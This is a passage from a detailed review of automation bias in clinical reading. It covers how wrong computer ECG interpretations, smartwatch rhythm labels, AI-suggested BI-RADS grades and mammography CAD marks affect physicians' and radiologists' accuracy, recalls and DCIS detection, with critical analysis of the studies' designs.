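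In that study, medical students gained 19.9 points, primary care physicians 12.9 and cardiology trainees 10.9. These results count against the view in EMOttawa Blog (2021), an emergency medicine site, that the computer makes experienced readers much stronger and can mislead novices. Novices seem easier to mislead, but they also gain the most when the printout is right.

### The same reading, a different treatment

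Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, found an effect that would not show in the physician's written reading. At teaching conferences, 105 internal medicine and emergency medicine residents heard a short case and took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, but some also carried a false computer statement of acute ischaemia (too little blood reaching part of the heart muscle).

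The false statement did not detectably change how the residents read the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who had seen it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who had not. Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%.

The residents most likely treated the printout as a second opinion, so a resident who already suspected ischaemia became sure enough to act when the same word was on the printout. This is partly reasonable. Suppose a resident puts the chance of ischaemia at 50% and knows that the software prints "ischaemia" four times as often on tracings that show it as on tracings that don't. The printout should raise the resident's estimate to 80%. But this holds only if the software's reading is independent of the resident's. If the same misleading wave shape led to both readings,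 the printout adds much less.

Comparing computer statements with signed reports can therefore miss harm altogether. If a resident would have written "ischaemia" with or without the printout, the report will not show the printout's influence, but the patient may still have an unnecessary procedure because of it. Southern and Arnsten concluded that studies of physicians' readings alone will underestimate the effect of computer errors.

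The study tested only one ECG. A different false statement, such as one reporting an old infarct that needs no urgent treatment, might not have changed management. If the groups were about equal in size, 30% and 10% represent roughly 16 and 5 residents.

In a 2026 breast imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw cancer risk estimates from a language model, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Residents chose the right BI-RADS grade in 72.7% of assessments with a correct estimate and 62.0% with a wrong one, a gap that chance could explain. They chose the right next step in 84.0% and 67.3%, a larger gap that is less likely to be due to chance. The study had no group that worked without estimates, so it can't show how much of the gap the wrong estimates caused.

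### One suggestion or four

Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, collected 9,000 ECG readings, far more than the earlier experiments on wrong advice. Fifteen junior cardiology fellows and fifteen fellows from other specialties at a Czech university hospital each read the same 100 tracings three times, with four-week gaps:

- In one round they had the tracing alone.
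- In another they saw one suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for half of the tracings, and could confirm it or write their own.
- In the last they chose among four suggestions, one of which was always right.

Half of the fellows started with the tracing alone and half with the single suggestion, to reduce the effect of practice.

When the single suggestion was right, the cardiology fellows accepted it 89.6% of the time and the other readers 87.5%. When it was wrong, the fellows accepted it 30.7% of the time and the other readers 42.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The fellows read more accurately overall, but the gap disappeared when the suggestion was correct, presumably because anyone could copy the right answer.

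*Automation bias in medicine* (2018), a further analysis of the same readings, reports that accuracy fell by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the others when the suggestion was wrong. The fellows' confidence also became less reliable as a sign of whether they were right. This matters because doubt prompts a physician to look again, repeat the ECG or call a cardiologist.

Cardiology fellows who read a tracing correctly were slightly less confident when the computer's suggestion was wrong. On a ten-point scale, they rated their confidence at 7.76 on average when the suggestion disagreed with them and 8.40 when it agreed.

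Fellows choosing among four suggestions did better than those reading alone. Novotny and colleagues suggest that ECG machines should print several possible diagnoses, because a reader given only one anchors on it instead of comparing alternatives. The evidence for this is weak because the right answer was always on the list, so a guess would succeed a quarter of the time. This round also came after two earlier readings of the same tracings. A real machine's four diagnoses would sometimes omit the right one, and a reader might then be no better off.

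### Labels on smartwatch tracings

Smartwatches record one ECG lead instead of the standard 12, and the wearer may arrive at the clinic already knowing the watch's reading. Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, showed 40 such tracings to 196 primary care physicians in Israel. The patient in every case was a 70-year-old man with palpitations. The Apple Watch had mislabelled 20 of the tracings, ten as atrial fibrillation and ten as sinus rhythm.

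The physicians recognized 74.2% of the tracings that showed atrial fibrillation and 75.2% of those that showed sinus rhythm. A wrong computer label was associated with much higher odds of error, with an odds ratio of 32.3 for tracings of atrial fibrillation and 16.5 for sinus rhythm.

Odds are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, so an odds ratio of 32.3 doesn't mean that errors were 32 times as common. Half of the atrial fibrillation tracings were mislabelled, and about 26% of all answers on them were wrong. Combined with the odds ratio, these figures imply error rates of roughly 3% on correctly labelled tracings and 49% on mislabelled ones. For sinus rhythm, the rates are about 5% and 45%. These are approximations, because the published ratios may be adjusted for other features of the tracings.

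That gap is still very large, but the labels may not have caused all of it. Every tracing came with its label, so nobody knows how the physicians would have read the mislabelled ones unaided. Watches tend to mislabel noisy or unusual tracings, which are also hard for people to read. Physicians made more errors on tracings with artefacts, paced beats or an upside-down QRS complex. If a tracing without a clear P wave misled both the watch and the physician, the physician's error would count towards the odds ratio without any automation bias.

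The scoring probably also added to the apparent errors, because the researchers did not count it as correct when physicians answered that they would consult a colleague. On tracings of sinus rhythm, 13.2% of the answers were a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, and about 12% named another incorrect rhythm or asked for help. In a clinic, asking for help with a puzzling tracing is often the best response.

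In the study, physicians who often saw single-lead tracings made fewer errors (odds ratio 0.45), which suggests they may be less likely to accept a wrong label. Years in practice and self-rated confidence made no clear difference.

### Wrong grades on mammograms

The best-known experiment on mammograms used suggested grades, which are closer to an ECG's printed diagnosis than to CAD marks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS grades to 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested grades came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

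| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong grade to more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. This group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic can lead to an unnecessary recall or biopsy.

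The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without the system, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging noted. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right on 50% of the mammograms unaided, each effect would be about 30 points. In the Tsai trial, which had an unaided comparison, correct advice changed accuracy more than wrong advice did. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to grade. The figure for the very experienced group comes from five people.

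Even so, trained radiologists reading alone would be very unlikely to grade only one mammogram in five correctly. The wrong suggestions almost certainly caused many of the errors, particularly among the less experienced readers.

### How far the experiments apply to the clinic

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts that Dratsch and colleagues showed that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice. He does not accept their figures as estimates of the effect in routine screening, because the study used a simulated system that was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

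The simulated system is the least troubling of these limits, because the radiologists thought it was real. But real systems can have much milder effects. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents used a commercial AI tool and changed only 9.7% of their 2,230 grades after seeing its output. Their agreement with experts improved modestly.

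That study has the opposite bias, though. The residents graded every mammogram alone first and saw their earlier grades in the second session, which probably made them reluctant to change them. Cîrlig and colleagues also note that because the residents did no second reading without AI, the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of looking again.

The high error rates in these experiments matter less than they may seem to, because the results cover only the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Readers who keep meeting errors may also become suspicious, so a tool that is wrong once in fifty cases might be more likely to mislead them on each wrong case, while harming fewer patients overall. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the error rate. For ECGs, the experimental rates are also not so far from practice. Software was wrong in some respect on about 39%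 of the tracings that Kraik and colleagues checked, compared with 50% of the single suggestions in Novotny and colleagues' experiment.

The lack of stakes could raise or lower the error rate. A physician with a real patient has more reason to be careful and more information than the tracing alone. The Czech fellows had no patient history, but they also had no time limit, while a physician in an emergency department may have a few seconds and several interruptions. Stakes alone do not prevent these errors, since primary care physicians in the Swedish records accepted nearly half of the software's false readings of real patients' ECGs.

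The choice of tracings is a serious problem for Avidan and colleagues, and possibly for Dratsch and colleagues, because nobody in their studies read the same material without the machine's answer. It does not undermine Hillson and colleagues' finding or the Tsai trial. Those two experiments are old and small, but they are the best evidence that a wrong printout changes a physician's diagnosis. Neither tested the specialists who sign most ECG reports. Novotny and colleagues wanted to repeat their experiment with consultants (fully trained specialists), but not enough were available.

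The word "automation" may also be too narrow for this problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. If the same is true of ECGs, a report that contains both the computer statement and an emergency physician's preliminary reading exposes the overreader to two sources of the same bias.

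Dratsch and his colleagues propose several safeguards, including showing how confident the system is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence on training is not encouraging. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had none. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

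## Computer marks on mammograms and their effect on cancer screening

The experiments on wrong advice lasted a few sittings, and researchers often chose the errors. Mammography CAD offers a much larger test, because American radiologists used it on most of the country's screening mammograms for years while cancer registries recorded which women had cancer. A CAD mark points to a spot without giving a diagnosis, so the radiologist has no wrong answer to copy. Its value depends on whether a second look at the marked spots finds cancers the radiologist would have missed, and on how many healthy women radiologists recall because of it.

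### How CAD became routine

The FDA approved CAD in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists were still using it on less than 5% of US screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to cover CAD, and Medicare increased its payment for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

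The extra payment was probably the main reason CAD use grew, but digital mammography spread over the same years and removed the need to scan each film before the software could analyse it. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, digital mammograms read with CAD made up 5% of screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012.

Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total cost at over $400 million a year. That total is plausible, since their other figures imply about 26 million screening examinations a year with CAD, or roughly $15 each.

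Most of this growth came before anyone had studied CAD on a large scale in ordinary American practice. When a critical study appeared in 2007, insurers threatened to cut their payments, according to *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008), on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In a comment published with MDedge's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy*, Joshua Fenton, the University of California, Davis, physician who led that study, later called on Congress to end Medicare coverage of CAD.

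The separate fee ended in 2017, when new US billing codes for mammography included CAD in the price of the examination. A practice now gets the same payment whether or not it uses the software. *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, a 2020 paper, describes CAD as still in frequent use in the United States.

### One extra cancer among thousands of marks

The most optimistic estimate is that CAD helps radiologists find 20% more cancers, which is close to the result of a 2001 study of 12,860 women in Texas by Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey. A radiologist working without CAD finds four or five cancers per 1,000 women screened, so a 20% gain would be about one more per 1,000.

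Lehman and colleagues calculated that the software would put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the 1,000 women's mammograms. The radiologist would have to act on the one mark that showed a missed cancer and dismiss nearly all the others.

The Swedish review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) gives a ratio of 400 false marks for each true one. This sounds much better than 2,000 to 1 because it counts every cancer the software marks, including those the radiologist would have found anyway. Two false marks per examination make 2,000 per 1,000 women, and if the software also marks five cancers, the ratio is 400 to 1. If the radiologist had missed only one of those five, the ratio for that cancer is 2,000 to 1.

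Radiologists therefore have to ignore nearly all the false marks. If they acted on just 1% of them, and each belonged to a different woman, they would recall 20 to 40 more healthy women per 1,000 to find one more cancer. Because nearly all the marks are false, radiologists also get used to dismissing them, so they are more likely to dismiss the one useful mark too.

### What happened in US practices

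Fenton's 2007 study covered 429,345 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, all using R2 Technology's ImageChecker. These are the seven facilities' results before and after adoption.

| Seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
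| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With computer marks, radiologists recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, both far more than chance would explain. The software placed two to four false marks on each mammogram, so 31 extra recalls per 1,000 women imply that radiologists dismissed about 99% of these marks.

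The gain in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so a gain of 3.6 percentage points amounts to detecting cancer in about six more women. Detection hardly rose despite the higher sensitivity, because the registries recorded slightly fewer cancers per 1,000 mammograms after adoption.

Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. That estimate is consistent with CAD finding about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a figure that assumes the 3.6-point gain was real. If the gain was due to chance, the extra recalls may have found no additional cancers.

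Across all 43 facilities, after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. A lower threshold for recall would not by itself have changed the AUC, so the difference suggests that radiologists using CAD were somewhat worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. However, the facilities that bought CAD may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

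Critics objected that only 7% of the mammograms in the study had been read with CAD and that the radiologists were still learning to use it. Yee reported that the radiologists had read an average of 821 mammograms with CAD. Fenton's team had partly tested for a learning effect by leaving out each facility's first three months with the software, and the results were similar. But three months may be too short for a radiologist who reads only a few mammograms a day to learn to use CAD.

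A second, much larger study led by Fenton, published in 2011, covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that specificity at the adopting facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That increase in recalls was about a sixth of the one in the 2007 study. The two studies probably share some data, since they used the same consortium of registries and their years overlap, so the second is not a fully independent check.

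The odds of finding a cancer were again about the same with CAD as without it (odds ratio 1.01), according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011). Invasive cancers found with CAD were no more likely than those found without it to be at the earliest stage (0.97) or to measure 15 mm or less (0.92). None of the three ratios differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount.

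Supporters of CAD replied that film was out of date. With film, the software had to work from a scan, which could add noise. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant quoted in AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, said that newer software also made fewer false marks.

Lehman and colleagues addressed the objection about film by using only digital mammograms, 625,625 of them from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and specificity was nearly the same (91.6% and 91.4%). The cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 examinations in both groups. The results did not change when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, which tests the objection about learning better than excluding three months does.

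CAD no longer raised the recall rate either (8.7% with CAD, 9.1% without). Better software may explain this, or radiologists may have learned to pay little attention to the marks, in which case they would recall no more women and find no more cancers. A large reader study using images from a US trial, the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), supports the second explanation. Lehman and colleagues report its conclusion that the marks did not influence radiologists overall.

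One result in Lehman and colleagues' study suggests that CAD did harm. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

This result is hard to ignore because comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill. But it rests on few cancers. These radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's average rate, those would include about 225 cancers, of which the radiologists would have missed about two dozen. A handful more misses would have brought the ratio much closer to 1. Lehman and colleagues caution that the finding comes from a subgroup. The radiologists may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, but the registries don't record where the software put its marks,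 so this can't be checked.

### The best case for CAD

The strongest results for CAD come from sequential studies like Freer and Ulissey's, in which the same reader interprets each mammogram without CAD and then, within minutes, with it. Because both readings are of the same women, differences in age or breast density cannot explain the results.

The design has its own bias, which favors the marks. If radiologists use the marks as the FDA intended, only to add spots for follow-up, they can never find fewer cancers after seeing the marks than before. A radiologist who knows the marks are coming may also search less carefully the first time, so that cancers a careful unaided reading would have found are attributed to the marks.

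Laboratory tests can make the extra detections from CAD look large relative to the extra false recalls because the tests contain so many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms that had passed as negative, 31 of them from women who later developed interval cancers. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, and wrongly recalled women in 23.9% of readings instead of 16.9%. Across all the radiologists, that is 58 more detections and 118 more false recalls, or about two extra false recalls for each extra detection.

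In a screening clinic with five cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes in sensitivity and false recalls would lead to 0.5 more cancers detected and 70 more false recalls per 1,000 women, or 140 false recalls for each additional cancer. Fenton's team calculated a similar figure, 157, from clinical records. Laboratory and clinical studies may therefore differ less on CAD's effect on radiologists than their headline numbers suggest.

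Matthew Gromet, then head of breast imaging at Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina, published the best-known American rebuttal to the 2007 study. His practice had two radiologists read every screening mammogram until 2003, then switched to one radiologist with CAD. He compared 112,413 examinations from before the switch with 118,808 from after it, all read by the same nine experienced radiologists.

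| Charlotte Radiology | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Sensitivity was nine percentage points higher with CAD than for the first reader alone, but CAD led to four more recalls per 1,000 women. The second human reader also helped but led to 140 additional biopsies, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008).

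Yet the detection rate with CAD was only 2% higher than the first reader's and lower than that of two readers, even though reading with CAD had the highest sensitivity of the three. Dividing the detection rate by the sensitivity gives the total number of cancers in each period, about 5.1 per 1,000 examinations before the switch and 4.6 after it. So most of the gain in sensitivity came from a fall in known missed cancers, from 0.9 to 0.4 per 1,000.

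CAD could have caused that fall by helping radiologists catch cancers that would have surfaced later. But then the detection rate should have risen by about as much as the misses fell, unless the women screened after 2003 had fewer cancers. Incomplete records of interval cancers in the later years would also explain the fall. Azavedo and colleagues could not tell how long Gromet had followed the women, and they rated the study's quality as low.

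*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), an English randomized trial known as CADET II, is better evidence. The researchers recruited 31,057 women at three screening centres and assigned 28,204 of them to have their mammograms read by two readers and, separately, by one reader with CAD. Of the 227 cancers found, double reading detected 199 and single reading with CAD detected 198. Double reading recalled 3.4% of women and single reading with CAD recalled 3.9%, or about 140 more women.

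The two methods found largely the same cancers. Of the 227 cancers, both methods detected 170, only double reading detected 29, and only CAD with one reader detected 28. Because few of the women had complete follow-up, cancers that both methods missed are largely absent from the count, so the sensitivity of about 87% for each method is probably too high.

CADET II had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it can't show directly that the marks added anything. Their effect can be estimated indirectly from earlier research, cited by Azavedo and colleagues, in which a second reader raised detection by 5% to 17%. If that held in the English centres, one unaided reader would have found about 170 to 190 of the cancers, and CAD would account for another 8 to 28, or 0.3 to 1 per 1,000 women. The top of this range matches the most optimistic American estimate.

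The estimate assumes that the readers working with CAD were no better or more careful than those in the double-reading group. Azavedo and colleagues had other reservations, including the use of scanned film and the readers' unusual experience. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that one reader with CAD is as accurate as two.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the results are arranged by what CAD was up against.

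| Study | Comparison | Cancers per 1,000, without CAD → with CAD | Recall rate, without CAD → with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's 2007 study | Same facilities before CAD | 4.15 → 4.20 | 10.1% → 13.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Radiologists without CAD | 4.1 → 4.1 | 9.1% → 8.7% |
| Gromet | First reader alone | 4.12 → 4.20 | 10.2% → 10.6% |
| Gromet | Two readers | 4.46 → 4.20 | 11.9% → 10.6% |
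| CADET II | Two readers | 7.06 → 7.02 | 3.4% → 3.9% |

CAD barely changed cancer detection compared with one unaided reader, even in data from Gromet, its leading defender. Compared with two readers, its detection rate was equal or slightly lower. The shortfall in Gromet's data could be due to chance, as could similar shortfalls in two smaller studies, one British and one American, that Azavedo and colleagues reviewed.

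Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, pooled ten studies that compared single readers with and without CAD. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of detecting cancer was 0.96 to 1.13, which is consistent with no effect or a modest gain. The interval for recall was 1.09 to 1.12, a clear increase. Double reading with arbitration, in which a further reading settles disagreements, raised detection (1.02 to 1.15) and lowered recall (0.92 to 0.96).

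Arbitration can lower the recall rate because the second reader can also argue that a suspicious spot is harmless, whereas a CAD mark can only point to more places. In an earlier British assessment, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues similarly attributed the disappointing results to prompts that could not help readers make decisions and software that was poor at picking up subtle cancers. They did not find a case for using CAD in the British national programme.

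The studies also differed in their readers and screening programmes. Every CADET II reader had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and Gromet's radiologists averaged 9,531. At the seven facilities in Fenton's 2007 study, radiologists who read more than 2,000 a year accounted for only about half of the mammograms. Experienced high-volume readers are probably better at dismissing false marks, which would help explain why recalls rose so much at those seven facilities and so little in Charlotte, but not why detection hardly changed in either place.

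European guidelines also recommend a recall rate below 5%, while rates of 8% to 12% were common in the American studies. English women are screened less often, so more cancers appear between visits and there are more for CAD to mark.

The same result can therefore justify different decisions in different countries. In England, CAD might have replaced one of two readers, saving scarce staff time but causing some extra recalls. The CADET II researchers thought it could also raise detection to the level of double reading in countries where one reader is standard. One reader is standard in the United States, but the large studies there did not find that improvement.

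### More carcinoma in situ

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells confined to a milk duct. Some cases become invasive cancer, which can spread, and others never would. Radiologists and registries usually count DCIS as breast cancer, so the detection rate can be 4.1 per 1,000 both with and without CAD even if the proportion of DCIS among those cancers changes.

In Fenton's 2007 study, detection of DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after the facilities adopted CAD, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance, but DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of all cancers found, which is just significant. Lehman and colleagues also found more DCIS with CAD in digital mammograms, at 1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations compared with 0.9 without it (adjusted odds ratio 1.39, 1.03 to 1.87). Because the increase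 in DCIS appeared again in different data and with newer images, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The software's design may explain this. DCIS, the type of cancer whose early detection has the least certain benefit, often shows up as microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that are bright and easy for a program to pick out. According to Azavedo and colleagues, CAD marks 98% to 99% of cancers that appear this way, but these make up only 15% to 20% of the cancers found at screening. CAD marks 75% to 89% of cancers that appear as masses or distorted tissue, and as few as 50% in some studies.

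Sensitivity barely reflects this change. A missed DCIS rarely causes symptoms, so it is seldom found within a year, and the researchers count the mammogram as a true negative. This is why Lehman and colleagues found more DCIS with CAD but no higher sensitivity for it (93.2% with CAD and 94.3% without).

If CAD caused the measured difference in DCIS, then at about 26 million examinations a year, roughly 6,000 more women would be diagnosed with DCIS annually in the United States. Some of these women would otherwise develop invasive cancer, which treatment may prevent. Others would have surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, for DCIS that would never have harmed them. No test can yet identify which women are overdiagnosed in this way.

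Age affects the balance, since an older woman is more likely to die of something else before a slow-growing lesion causes harm. In 2013 Fenton and colleagues published a study of women on Medicare, the largest comparison of short-term results with and without CAD at the time. The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, reports that the study linked CAD to about 17% more diagnoses of DCIS, about 6% more diagnoses of early-stage invasive cancer, and more unnecessary follow-up tests. Fenton commented that DCIS "progresses slowly, if at all".

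The 6% figure is the best evidence for CAD from ordinary American practice, because invasive cancer is more dangerous than DCIS and the purpose of screening is to find it earlier. The figure conflicts with the 2011 study, which found no shift towards earlier stages. The results could differ because the women on Medicare were older, and some of the small invasive cancers found in older women may also be overdiagnosed.

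### Accuracy and stage, but not deaths

Researchers concluded that CAD did not improve screening in the United States because radiologists using it did not detect more cancers overall or recall women more accurately. In the 2011 study, they also did not find invasive cancers earlier. Nobody measured whether fewer women died with CAD. Azavedo and colleagues found no randomized trial comparing survival between CAD and double reading, and the American studies followed most women for about a year after each mammogram.

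CAD can prevent a death only if it helps a radiologist find a dangerous cancer earlier than they otherwise would have. Fenton's team found in 2011 that CAD, as practices were using it, did not help radiologists find invasive cancer earlier, so they concluded that it "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality".

The upper confidence limit on the odds ratio for detecting any cancer with CAD was 1.15 in Lehman and colleagues' study and 1.13 in Taylor and Potts's. These results are compatible with a 10% increase in the odds of detection but very hard to reconcile with a 20% increase. For invasive cancer alone, Lehman and colleagues' upper limit was 1.08. A benefit of a few percent is possible, and across millions of women it would save some lives.

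Interval cancers, which are diagnosed in the year after a negative screen, are the closest available proxy for deaths because finding more harmless DCIS does not reduce them. If CAD caught dangerous cancers earlier, interval cancers should be less common with it. Lehman and colleagues instead found 0.76 per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.62 without, though chance could explain the difference.

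The harms are easier to measure because they happen soon after the screen and to more people. A woman recalled because of a false mark has to return for more imaging and wait for the result, and sometimes has a biopsy. The rates in the 2007 study would mean about 30 more such recalls for every 1,000 women, and those in the 2011 study about five more. Lehman and colleagues found no such increase.

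A trial to determine whether CAD affects breast cancer deaths would have had to be enormous. Fenton's team calculated in 2007 that even a reliable comparison of sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, and deaths from breast cancer are much rarer than diagnoses. The trial would also have needed women whose radiologists did not use CAD, who became hard to find. By 2015, when Lehman and colleagues published their results, radiologists were using CAD on more than 90% of US mammograms, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

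## Cancers the computer did not mark, and the order of reading

American cancer registries can't show whether radiologists made errors of omission by taking an unmarked mammogram as a sign of health.

In principle, CAD could not cause radiologists to miss cancers it left unmarked, because they were to use the marks only to add findings. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, notes that radiologists must not disregard findings that the software did not mark. The ImageChecker's labelling stated that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography", as quoted in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013).

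### Twenty cancers the software missed

Testing that assurance requires many cancers that the software failed to mark, and ordinary sets of mammograms contain few. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, got such cases from the ImageChecker's developers. Their set had 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked only the wrong places in 11 of the cancer cases and nothing in nine.

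Twenty British film readers, 12 of them radiologists and most of the others specially trained radiographers, read the cases with CAD and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but this figure was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD, to check whether the cancers were simply hard to see.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
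|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

On average, readers with CAD recalled about 16 of the 30 cancers, and readers without it recalled about 20. The nine cancers that CAD did not mark accounted for roughly half of that difference.

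Six senior readers went back over the cancers, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. But this comparison includes only four or five cancers (the paper's table and text differ by one), because four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked.

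A bigger worry is that the readers were not randomly assigned. The CAD group was less likely to recall women in general, including healthy women and women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Its odds of recalling a woman were roughly half those of the other group in four rows of the table, and about a third for the unmarked cancers. A general reluctance to recall could therefore explain much of the gap, with the missing marks explaining the rest. That reluctance may have come from working with CAD, or these 20 readers may have been cautious about recalling women anyway. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation, since the CAD group had twice as many radiologists.

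The readers seem not to have noticed how many more cancers the software was missing. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire comparing this set with those in an earlier trial, where the software had missed about a third of the cancers rather than two thirds. Four of them thought it had missed the same proportion in both. Five found the marks more useful than before, because fewer were distracting.

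### When a missing mark is evidence

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. A reader might search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly and never see the cancer. Or the reader might see it, be unsure what it is, and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. In that case the reader is using CAD to diagnose, which its makers never intended.

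Both habits are understandable. All 20 CAD readers had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked cases from healthy women. An unmarked case in that trial had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 4 chance of being cancer, well below the average for the set. In the new set the chance was 1 in 3, and nobody had told the readers about the change.

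However, the absence of a mark is least informative in the cases where readers most want help. Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the 60 cancers from the earlier trial by how many readers had missed them without CAD. The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 that at least half of the readers had missed.

If the software never marked harmless spots, a missing mark would cut the odds that a spot was an easy cancer by about four-fifths, but the odds that it was a difficult cancer by only about a quarter. Because the software does mark harmless spots, a missing mark is even weaker evidence than this. A radiologist who hesitates over a faint shadow and is reassured by a missing mark is relying on experience that comes mostly from obvious cancers.

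### The same readers, with and without marks

In a 2006 study by Stephen Taplin and colleagues, reported in Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without, six months apart. Comparing each radiologist with themselves avoided the problem of unequal groups. Of the women, 114 developed cancer within a year of the mammogram, 113 developed it in the following year, and 114 remained cancer-free.

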